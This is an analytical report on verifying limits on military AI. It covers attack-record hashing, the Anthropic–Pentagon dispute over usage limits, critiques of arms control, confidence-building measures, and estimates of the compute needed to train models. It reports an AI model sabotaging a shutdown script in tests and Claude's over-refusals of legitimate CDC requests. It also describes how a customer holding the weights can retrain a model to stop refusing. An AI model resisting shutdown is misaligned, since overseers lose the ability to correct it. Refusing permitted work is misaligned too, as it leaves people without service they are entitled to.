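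The strike used Tomahawk missiles, which are not the kind of remotely operated weapon the scheme was designed for. But if the same records existed for this strike, they might well have passed the test of human control, because they would have shown that an identified person gave the order before the launch. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (AP, 2026) reports that a UN mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, so the missiles went where someone had sent them. The record of what was on the screen would have been the useful evidence, because inspectors could have used it to check whether the officers who approved the target saw a recent satellite image, which showed a sports field and brightly painted walls, or only a label from an old file.

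They could also have measured how long the officers looked at each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that average is a poor measure of the time spent on any single decision, because many teams can work at once and some targets had been prepared years earlier. Former officials told O'Connor that the people behind such systems may be unable to keep up. Records of individual approvals would test that suspicion.

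### Getting the records

Minab also illustrates the last step of the scheme, in which a state hands over evidence about its own conduct. In July 2026, members of Congress were demanding the results of the inquiry (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). AP reports that the US government did not answer the UN mission's requests for information and meetings. By late October, almost eight months after the strike, the Pentagon had published nothing, according to EconoTimes.

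The United States had no treaty obligation to release this material, so the episode does not show that it would break one. The episode does show a limit of hashes, which can reveal that a state changed a record before handing it over but cannot give inspectors access to a record the state withholds. The treaty would have to count an unexplained refusal as a violation in itself, because otherwise a state would always do best by not answering awkward requests.

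The equipment is a smaller obstacle. Altmann points out that armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. They would need to add the hash software, the glass boxes and a way to read them, at negligible cost compared with the weapons. This is most plausible for large drones flown from a fixed station. A soldier who flies a small drone from a trench, using video goggles and a handheld controller, has no console that a camera could film.

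In 2024 Altmann still described the scheme as a concept that needed to be developed and tested. Researchers could begin by simulating the glass boxes and their communications, and by systematically studying ways to cheat. Tests on real weapons would require governments to take part. Altmann suggests the UK–Norway Initiative as a model. In that project, the two countries practised verifying the dismantling of a nuclear warhead without revealing its design.

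States could also try the method before agreeing on a treaty. They would deposit their hashes with an intermediary that both sides trust. After a disputed attack, the accused state could release its record and have the intermediary confirm that nobody had altered it. A state would presumably do this only when the record cleared it. But if it had released its records after nine disputed attacks and refused after the tenth, other governments would suspect that the tenth record incriminated it.

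## The case for limits set by the company that supplies the model

Armed forces license some general models from private companies, which can set conditions on their use without waiting for a treaty. In July 2025 the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Within eight months the department had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on use.

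### Four kinds of limit

Suppose an intelligence officer uses a licensed language model to sort reports and suggest targets for a strike. The company that supplies the model can restrict this use in four ways.

The supplier can forbid certain uses in its contract. Such a clause is easy to write, but it works only if the customer is honest or someone notices a breach.

The company can also train the model to refuse forbidden requests by rewarding it when it does so. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, so every copy of the model has it. But the model can judge a request only by the words it receives, which may not reveal the purpose. An officer who asks which of 40 vehicles has moved most since Tuesday may be choosing a target or planning a traffic survey. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some requests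 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

A filter is a separate program that scores each request or answer for risk and can block it. A usage log keeps a record for later review. Filters make mistakes too. If a headquarters sent 50,000 legitimate requests a day and the filter wrongly blocked one in a thousand, 50 would fail every day, which an office could tolerate more easily than a unit under fire could.

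Finally, the company can keep the model on its own servers and send back only the answers. It can then cut off a customer that breaks the rules. Filters and logs depend on this arrangement, because a customer that runs the model on its own machines can leave them out.

### The dispute with Anthropic

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed public account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had loosened its terms for them. By January 2026 the terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

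In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" instead. The following January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives two reasons for refusing. The company considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and believed that using them this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians. It also regarded mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also told the department that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. If he is right, a promise to obey the law would not be enough to prevent such surveillance.

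The department's main reason was that a supplier should not hold a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit.

A third complaint was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Press reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identify the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the court order, Amodei assured the department that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop it. In *Where things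 stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a part in operational decisions.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department's position, argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that armed forces face operational uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This argument is strong against a limit that requires a telephone call during an attack, but weaker against a rule agreed in advance, because commanders can plan around a use they know the contract excludes.

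Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential to the department.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic received formal notice of the label on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

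### The agreement with OpenAI

OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. Two of these are the limits Anthropic had refused to drop. But OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", and the published contract language is narrower than its red line on weapons. The clause bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not forbid the use.

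OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit. The published extract only partly supports this. It gives a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites for testing requirements, but the sentence that sets the limit refers to law, regulation and policy without a date.

A few days later, on 2 March, the parties made the wording on surveillance firmer by adding a ban on tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers, though the ban covers only intentional surveillance. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

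OpenAI relies heavily on hosting to enforce its limits. It supplies the model only through the cloud, runs and updates the filters, and has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved in the work. It can end the contract if the department breaks the terms. OpenAI argues that a cloud-only model could not power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need the model on board.

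A model that runs only in a data centre cannot guide a drone that has to keep choosing targets after jamming cuts its radio link. But it could still choose targets for weapons that receive them before launch. For example, it could pick a building from satellite images and send the coordinates to a cruise missile without anyone judging the choice. Preventing this would depend on the contract, the filters and the staff.

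*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the department also sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised the dispute in *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026). The phrase appears in a contract document that OpenAI accepted on 6 February, according to another document signed by both parties. OpenAI says the text was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the final agreement does not contain it. The department says no current contract contains it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later.

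The published evidence shows that a large customer can bargain over how a model is trained as well as over the text of a contract, but it does not establish which account is right.

### What the supplier can see

A supplier's ability to enforce its limits depends on where the model runs. On an isolated classified network, a contractor or cloud provider typically runs the model on computers that the supplier cannot reach. If the supplier hands over the weights, the armed forces can change the model themselves.

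| | Company cloud | Isolated classified network | Weights handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and answers | Visible to the company, within the contract and secrecy rules | Not visible | Not visible |
| Stopping a forbidden request | Filters and trained refusals | Trained refusals only | Trained refusals, until the customer removes them |
| Changing or withdrawing the model | At any time | Only by changing or withholding the next version | Only by withholding the next version, while the customer improves the old one |
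| Likely evidence of a breach | Logs | Contractors, staff or the press | Leaks, the press or wreckage |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the defence department's requests to Claude on the defence networks, or alter or shut down a model in use. A monitor gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The court described Anthropic's usage policy as a purely contractual limit.

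When a model moves from the company's cloud to an isolated network, the supplier can therefore no longer see what the customer is doing. Anthropic said in February that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission, but it was poorly placed to know. The statement also suggests that the limits had not yet been tested by a customer who wanted to cross them.

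When a model runs on an isolated network, the supplier still controls the next version. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it. It could make the replacement stricter or decline to deliver it, but the old model would keep working. The supplier therefore gains influence over a period of months, as the old model falls behind, but has no influence over an attack planned for the next day.

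A supplier that hands over the weights loses most of its remaining ability to monitor and limit the model. The customer can copy the file, retrain the model to stop refusing and, if the model is small enough, load it onto a drone. The supplier could ask for attestation, or technical proof of what software each weapon is running, but an armed force that wanted the weights so it could be independent of its supplier would be very unlikely to agree.

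Oversight through the company's own cloud also has gaps. A log would contain an officer's request for a list of targets, but it probably wouldn't show whether a commander questioned the list. Employees with security clearances may also be unable to disclose a breach of the limits publicly, which leaves the company to complain privately or end the contract.

### Two court rulings and a change of supplier

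The department had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts. The older law covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 the California court set aside the label the department had applied under that law. Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper hearing beforehand. By then the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can read. The ruling left the department free to choose a different supplier.

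On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny reports that the two judges in the majority held that the law covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department could not keep using an old one forever. The majority therefore counted the influence that a supplier retains over a model on an isolated network as part of the security risk.

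Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it up because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

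OpenAI describes having much more technical control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude on the defence networks, yet the department signed with OpenAI, so a supplier's ability to interfere with its model was probably not the decisive issue. The appeals court's majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential. A supplier may be able to keep its filters as long as the customer makes the final decision on which uses are permitted.

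The department began replacing Claude before the litigation ended. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a nearly complete move away from Anthropic and the first wide use of leading models tuned for military work. Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of uses it opposed but did not stop the department from seeking the same uses from other suppliers.

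### Beyond one customer

Companies would have more influence if they all insisted on the same terms, since the department would then have to accept them or make do with weaker models. OpenAI asked the department to offer its terms to every AI company. But Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised its concerns, and after the September ruling any company that holds out takes the risk Henderson described.

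Armed forces can also do without a supplier. They can download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and run it on their own computers, where nobody outside can monitor or cut off their use. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, which may matter for planning a campaign but probably matters little for sorting drone footage. An army that trains its own small target recogniser has no outside supplier to restrict it. Supplier limits therefore apply mainly to the large models that headquarters use for intelligence, planning and lists of targets.

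A rival state can learn almost nothing from limits set by the company that supplies the model. The Intercept had to sue to obtain contracts that were still heavily redacted, and China has no access to OpenAI's logs or its cleared staff. The limits also do not bind China's own armed forces, so they do not give the United States the mutual restraint that a treaty is meant to provide.

A supplier's logs could still be useful under an agreement that states had reached by other means. The company could deposit hashes of its logs with an intermediary, as in the scheme for attack records, and release selected entries after a disputed strike. Because the company would keep the logs, the armed forces could not rewrite them alone. A rival state would still have to consider that the company and the armed forces answer to the same government, which threatened in February 2026 to compel a supplier to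 drop its limits.

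## The case against verified limits, and the case for openness instead

None of the methods described so far would let a state rule out that a rival's army had trained a small model in secret or installed one after inspectors left. Some security researchers conclude that arms control for AI is a mistake and that their own country should stay ahead. Others want rival armed forces to start with openness and agreed rules of conduct, and leave verified limits for later.

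### AI as an industrial capability

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue for staying ahead. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the article's part on verification, using ideas from a conversation with one of them.

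They argue that arms control wrongly treats AI as a class of weapon. Treaties work by counting and capping weapons, but a lawyer, a scammer and a biologist could all use the same general model on the same day. An inspector who listed the owner's equipment before and after these uses would find no change. In their view, states compete over chip-hours, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which suits inspections or caps.

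This argument is convincing for weights, which are files that can be copied, and for engineers, who can change jobs. It is too broad when applied to chips, because the data centres that train the largest models are hard to hide. The argument is also about general models, so it applies more to the planning systems used at headquarters than to the software a drone uses to recognise targets.

### Who would cheat

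Dodge and Hochberg expect that China would sign an agreement and break it, while American courts and officials would make the United States comply. They compare this with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet conduct in the Cold War. They argue that China would also gain from a treaty that everyone obeyed, because it is behind in general models and in the chips that run them, and a limit that slows everyone helps whoever is catching up.

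The worry about one-sided compliance has some support. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too. Democratic states were somewhat more likely to keep complying after their opponent had stopped, but Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". A democracy that discovered cheating would therefore probably not stay at a disadvantage for long. But a forbidden model could stay hidden for years, whereas violations in war are usually hard to miss.

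Dickow and colleagues used a game to explain arms races, and it also shows how much the value of a treaty depends on discovering cheating. A state gets 3 if it arms alone, 2 if both sides hold back, 1 if both arm and 0 if only its rival arms. As a simplification, we can treat these ranks as measures of real gains. Without a treaty, both states arm and each gets 1. If the United States signs and China cheats, the United States gets 0, or 1 if inspectors discover the cheating early enough for it to catch up. If the chance that China complies is only 20 per cent, signing is better than staying out only when the chance of discovering cheating in time is above 75 per cent. At exactly 75 per cent, signing yields 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, the same as staying out. If China is certain to cheat, signing is no better than staying out, even with perfect inspection.

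But China's decision depends on the same chance of discovery. If the United States complies, China gets 2 for complying too. Cheating gets it 3 if nobody notices and 1 if inspectors discover it in time, so cheating is the better choice on average only when the chance of discovery is below 50 per cent. The prediction that China would cheat therefore partly assumes that inspectors would miss it. A government that would rather race than accept mutual restraint would cheat whatever the chance of discovery. Dodge and Hochberg think China has such a government, because they regard its aims for the world order as fundamentally opposed to American ones.

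### Colin Gray's older argument

That belief about China's aims comes from an older line of thought. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) that political conflict drives arms races, so limits on weapons cannot end them. In his view, states can reach an agreement that restrains them only when they are friendly enough to hardly need it. Dodge and Hochberg think limits are even less promising for AI, because the technology in the weapons also runs the economy.

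Gray's argument would apply even if inspectors could read every weight in every model, so no technical advance of the kind described in earlier sections could refute it. It is also hard to test, because its supporters can count a failed treaty as confirmation and can always dismiss a successful one as an agreement about weapons that neither side much wanted.

CNAS, which cites Gray, accepts that states trust each other least where they most need to, but treats this as a reason arms control is rare, not as proof that it must fail. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded several treaties despite their hostility. Dodge and Hochberg reply that the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of keeping them.

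### Denying the rival the means

Dodge and Hochberg propose an alternative that needs no agreement with China. The United States and its allies would deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, cloud access to them, chip-making tools, software and skilled people, while developing their own AI as fast as possible. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's control of these supplies will last five to ten years, and think it will last ten only with strict enforcement.

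Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence suggests that enforcement is poor. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg present these leaks as proof that nobody could enforce an AI treaty, but the leaks also weaken denial, the policy they prefer. Denial can work despite more leakage than a treaty can, because it only has to slow a rival down and nobody has to verify that the rival is complying.

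Denying adversaries chips does very little to limit small military models. A target recogniser needs few chips to train and can run on one sold to the public. The Russian drone that chose its own target in August 2026 carried a commercial Nvidia module despite years of sanctions. An American lead in large models would not have kept that drone off the battlefield.

The article also contains evidence against hurrying. It reports tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such technology is "incredibly important". But export controls would not make American-held models safer, and going as fast as possible would leave less time to fix them.

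### What the American commission found

Sceptics could most easily quote the March 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). In a passage quoted in The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*, the commission called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". In the same passage, it urged the United States to develop technology for verifying future agreements, because legally binding limits would probably need it.

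The commission thus treated the inability to verify limits as a problem to work on. It also saw value in some promises that nobody could check. It wanted the nuclear powers to state that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and said such statements "could still be stabilizing".

The first half of the finding still holds for weapons in the field. Researchers have since made progress on re-running training and on attestation, but their methods work only with equipment that both sides trust.

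The commission opposed a ban on autonomous weapons for reasons besides verification. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, it also argued that a ban would deny the United States and its allies the benefit of using such weapons in future wars, and that well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war. Both arguments would still apply even if inspectors could perfectly verify compliance with a ban.

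A government that wants to keep a weapon can therefore call a limit unverifiable when it really objects to the limit itself. One test is whether it funds research to remove the stated obstacle. Baker and colleagues found grants for monitoring devices, a few million dollars a year, which is very little for a technology that the commission considered a likely condition of any binding agreement.

### Rules that do not depend on the code

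After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union looked for ways to avoid an unintended war. In 1963 they set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres between their warships and provided for regular consultations. These confidence-building measures did not limit any weapons or require inspectors.

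CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, applies the idea to military AI. They present their measures as ideas to examine and do not advocate any particular one. Arms control is outside the paper's scope, but they do not reject it. Scharre and Megan Lamberth have since argued that verified limits may be possible for some uses of AI. The table lists the main measures and the drawbacks Horowitz and Scharre see in each.

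| Measure | What states would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Principles or a code of conduct | State how they will use AI responsibly | A state that holds back because it trusts the code is vulnerable if a rival cheats |
| Talks between academics | Explore ideas without committing governments | The lack of commitment also limits the results |
| Talks between armed forces | Ask and answer questions about new systems | They are hardest to hold when trust is lowest |
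| Openness about testing | Publish how they test AI, without technical details | A rival may learn to build more reliable weapons |
| An autonomous incidents agreement | Agree how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near each other | A state may gain by breaking the rules |
| Markings | Show a machine's degree of autonomy with paint, lights or radio signals | Others may misread the signal, or the owner may lie |
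| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems out of certain places | The riskiest places are often those whose ownership states dispute |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Rule out automatic launch | A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want an automatic response |

Openness about testing is meant to keep rival armies from cutting their tests short because each expects the other to field a new system first. If both rush, they deploy unreliable machines, which could start a fight that nobody ordered. An army could reassure others by publishing, for example, that it tests its target-recognition systems in snow, in smoke and at night, while keeping the error rates secret. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, describing the process but not releasing the reviews.

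But better testing also gives the rival a better weapon. Horowitz and Scharre say each state would have to judge whether an adversary's AI is more dangerous to it when reliable or unreliable. The answer probably depends on where the system operates. Two navies patrolling the same strait in peacetime each benefit when the other's boats do not fire by mistake, but armies at war have no such shared interest in the accuracy of each other's drones.

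An incidents agreement would cover only visible conduct, so nobody would have to inspect software. Horowitz and Scharre suggest states could declare that their autonomous ships and aircraft will fire only if fired on first. If every state followed this rule perfectly, no machine would fire the first shot.

Sensors make mistakes, though. Suppose one boat misreads a flare as an attack and fires. The other boat is now under attack and returns fire. Both followed their programming, but each government has to work out whether the other meant to attack. An agreement would therefore also need minimum distances and a hotline, and perhaps a required delay before a machine may respond. Horowitz and Scharre themselves warn that machines are bad at understanding context in a crisis.

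Earlier agreements of this kind have a mixed record. China and the United States signed agreements in 1998 and 2014 to prevent accidents between their ships and aircraft, but incidents continued. Agreements between India and China did not prevent the border clashes of 2020, but Horowitz and Scharre think they probably kept the death toll down, because the soldiers mostly avoided using firearms. In the First World War, Germany at first tried to obey a rule that submarines must surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it. A surfaced submarine was an easy target, so the rule collapsed. Rules for autonomous systems will probably fail in the same way if obeying them means losing the system.

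There is some interest on the Chinese side. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, publicly proposed confidence-building measures with the United States covering military AI, modeled on the 1972 agreement.

Markings are weaker, because paint is easy to change. When a fighter pilot tips a wing to show the missiles underneath, the other pilot can see them. But an observer can't verify that a human controls a drone from a light that signals it, and a state planning a surprise attack would have a strong reason to leave the light on.

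### What states have declared so far

Governments have mostly adopted the first measure in the table, statements of principle. In early 2020 the US defence department adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In October 2022 the United States became one of 70 countries to favour limits on autonomous weapons at a United Nations committee, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*.

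In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states endorsed. They say they will test their military AI, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspections. China and Russia did not endorse it, so unlike the Cold War measures, it does not yet connect the rivals most likely to fight.

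An early version included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text left it out. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is close to what the American commission had recommended. Neither country can check the other's compliance, but Horowitz and Scharre argue that cheating on such a promise does little harm, because states will mostly sign it only if it matches what they already do. For the same reason, the promise probably does little to change how states behave.

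Many smaller countries want a binding treaty, not only declarations of this kind. *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists the results of regional conferences in 2023 and 2024, including the Belén Communiqué from Latin America and the Caribbean and the Freetown Communiqué from West Africa, which call for such a treaty. The governments behind these texts own few autonomous weapons, so their support does not restrain the main producers.

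Horowitz and Scharre warn that a principle loses its value when the state that announced it plainly acts against it. The American principle of traceability requires auditable methods and data sources, but it concerns the Pentagon's own staff and does not oblige the Pentagon to tell anyone else. For example, it did not require the Pentagon to publish its inquiry into the strike on the school in Minab.

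### Openness about whole armed forces

Lueck's fallback is openness about a country's military capabilities and strategies as a whole, not just its AI. Lueck argues that learned models make this openness more important because the older limits don't constrain them. Outsiders who can't tell which drones carry a target recogniser can still learn a great deal from how many drones an army has, where it keeps them and how it trains its units.

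Machine-learning models could also help check that information. Lueck describes a German project that used a line of sound and vibration sensors to identify types of military vehicle as they passed. It was right between 69 and 98 per cent of the time, and Lueck expected machine learning to keep the results near the upper figure. The same techniques can search more satellite images for bases and equipment than any team of analysts could handle.

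Governments have sometimes accepted less detailed monitoring than technology allowed. The Open Skies Treaty, which let states photograph each other's territory from the air, limited image resolution to 30 centimetres even though commercial satellites already matched or beat that. Lueck concludes that political will matters at least as much as technology here.

Lueck also sees a problem for the whole approach because confidence-building measures depend on trust between people. Officers who have watched each other's exercises or talked on a hotline may hesitate before treating a strange movement as an attack. If a weapon makes that decision itself, the officers' trust matters much less. Openness would help states most while humans still control the weapons, so it cannot fully replace a rule that keeps humans in control.

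### Why openness may not be enough

Thomas Reinhold, who proposed the separate limits on data, classifiers, models and effectors, holds that openness alone is not enough. Openness can slow an arms race driven by exaggerated fears, but it may speed one up if the fears are accurate. If an army truthfully announced that it had 40,000 drones able to search for people and attack them, its neighbours would have good reason to build their own.

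Altmann answers the sceptics differently, by disputing the premise they share with many supporters of openness. He argues that the attack records described earlier could help prove human control without anyone having to understand the model. That reply works for a rule about how armies use their weapons, but not for a limit on what the model can do, which is what Dodge and Hochberg have in mind.

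Confidence-building measures are also less useful to armies at war. Ukraine and Russia are not trying to avoid an accidental clash, and neither would explain its drone software to the other. The measures suit rivals that are at peace but often encounter each other, such as the American and Chinese navies.

### Keeping later limits possible

In their 2022 CNAS report, Scharre and Lamberth treat openness as preparation for arms control. They want governments and academics from rival countries to discuss possible limits, with AI scientists and engineers taking part so that the proposals are technically realistic. They also want better measurements of how fast AI is improving and spreading, which would help negotiators see which uses they could still control. They point out that the leading military powers met to discuss arms control in 17 years between 1874 and 1938, often without lasting results,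 and take this as a sign of how much patience even modest agreements require.

Scharre and Lamberth's other suggestion is to use export controls on key parts of the chip supply chain, so that production stays in few enough hands for states to restrict it later by agreement. Dodge and Hochberg's programme also uses the West's control of chips, but its purpose is to keep China behind. Scharre and Lamberth warn that a country cut off from a vital technology works harder to make its own, which is a risk for both plans. If China succeeded, the United States would lose its means of slowing China down, and a future treaty on chips would need China's consent as a producer.

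## Whether forbidden development can be detected

Supporters and opponents of verified limits disagree about whether a state could develop a forbidden model without other states noticing. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to try and doubt that inspectors would catch it. Gubrud and Altmann think the most dangerous autonomous weapons would need tests too large to hide. Both could be right because they are discussing different systems, and some military models need many millions of times more computing than others.

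### How much computing a model takes

Suppose a small image detector needs 30 billion arithmetic operations to process one image. Learning from an image takes about three times as many operations, because it includes correcting the weights. Training on each of 100,000 images 100 times therefore takes 30 billion × 3 × 100,000 × 100, or 9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At half that speed, one chip would finish the training in about 30 minutes. Small models often leave much of a large chip idle, but even at a twentieth of its top speed the chip would need only five hours.

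OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set thresholds for training compute, and the lowest threshold for monitoring is 10²² operations. The table compares these figures, assuming the chips run at half speed throughout. Its electricity figures use an estimate from Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) that each H100 draws about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling.

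| Training run | Operations | Time on one H100 | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image detector | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 30 minutes | 0.8 kWh |
| Lowest proposed threshold for monitoring | 10²² | 8 months | 9,000 kWh |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 years | 19 million kWh |
| A larger frontier model | 10²⁶ | 6,400 years | 90 million kWh |

The last run is about a hundred million times the size of the first, which trains the small detector. The last run uses as much electricity as 8,500 average American households use in a year, while the detector uses as much as one household does in 40 minutes. Developers rarely succeed on the first attempt, but a thousand attempts to train the detector would take one chip only three weeks and total less than a tenth of the lowest threshold.

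### What guides drones in the field

This arithmetic matters because evidence from Ukraine suggests that many useful weapons do not need models much larger than the detector. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and arms makers. It found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small data sets so that the models run on cheap chips and developers can retrain them quickly. For analysing drone footage, several specialised models were also more accurate than a single large one.

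A typical product is a module smaller than a bar of soap, with a chip, software and sometimes a camera. The same module can go into a small quadcopter, a long-range drone or a gun turret on a ground vehicle. Some reconnaissance drones, such as the German-designed Vector, carry a more powerful Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. Attack drones use simpler chips to save money, since most of them fly only once, according to an interview in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Manufacturers buy whichever Chinese or American parts are cheapest for the job.

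The Ukrainian network Zvook listens for drones and missiles and identifies them by sound. Each station costs about $500, including the microphone, the curved mirror that concentrates the sound and a shoebox-sized computer.

Combat software ran on cheap hardware before this war. In 2016, the air-combat program ALPHA, which Lueck cites, ran on a 35-dollar computer. In simulated fights it dodged missiles while firing at several targets, and Gene Lee, the colonel who flew against it, called it "the most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI I've seen to date". The example is now old, and it was always weaker evidence than the price suggests, because the 35 dollars paid for a computer to run the program, not to develop it, and a simulator is much simpler than a battlefield.

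Training data is easy to find too. The Ukrainian company ZIR System trained its detector on openly available data. Its module locks on to a target from a kilometre away and recognises infantry and civilian cars as well as tanks. Other companies use footage from their own operations or from social media. A state that had promised not to train its tank recogniser to recognise people would therefore not need a secret test range to collect pictures of them.

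Ukraine's defence ministry has built a large labelled data set with help from volunteers and private companies. The ministry lets approved developers train models on selected parts of it inside a protected computer system. A project with so many contributors is hard to keep secret, but knowing about it would not help an inspector much, because the same data can train both permitted and forbidden models.

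When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to record enough examples of its sound. It then updates all the stations remotely. Hardware changes take longer, and fitting ZIR's module to a new type of drone takes between several weeks and a month. Outsiders might notice an army fitting modules to thousands of aircraft, but not the software updates that follow.

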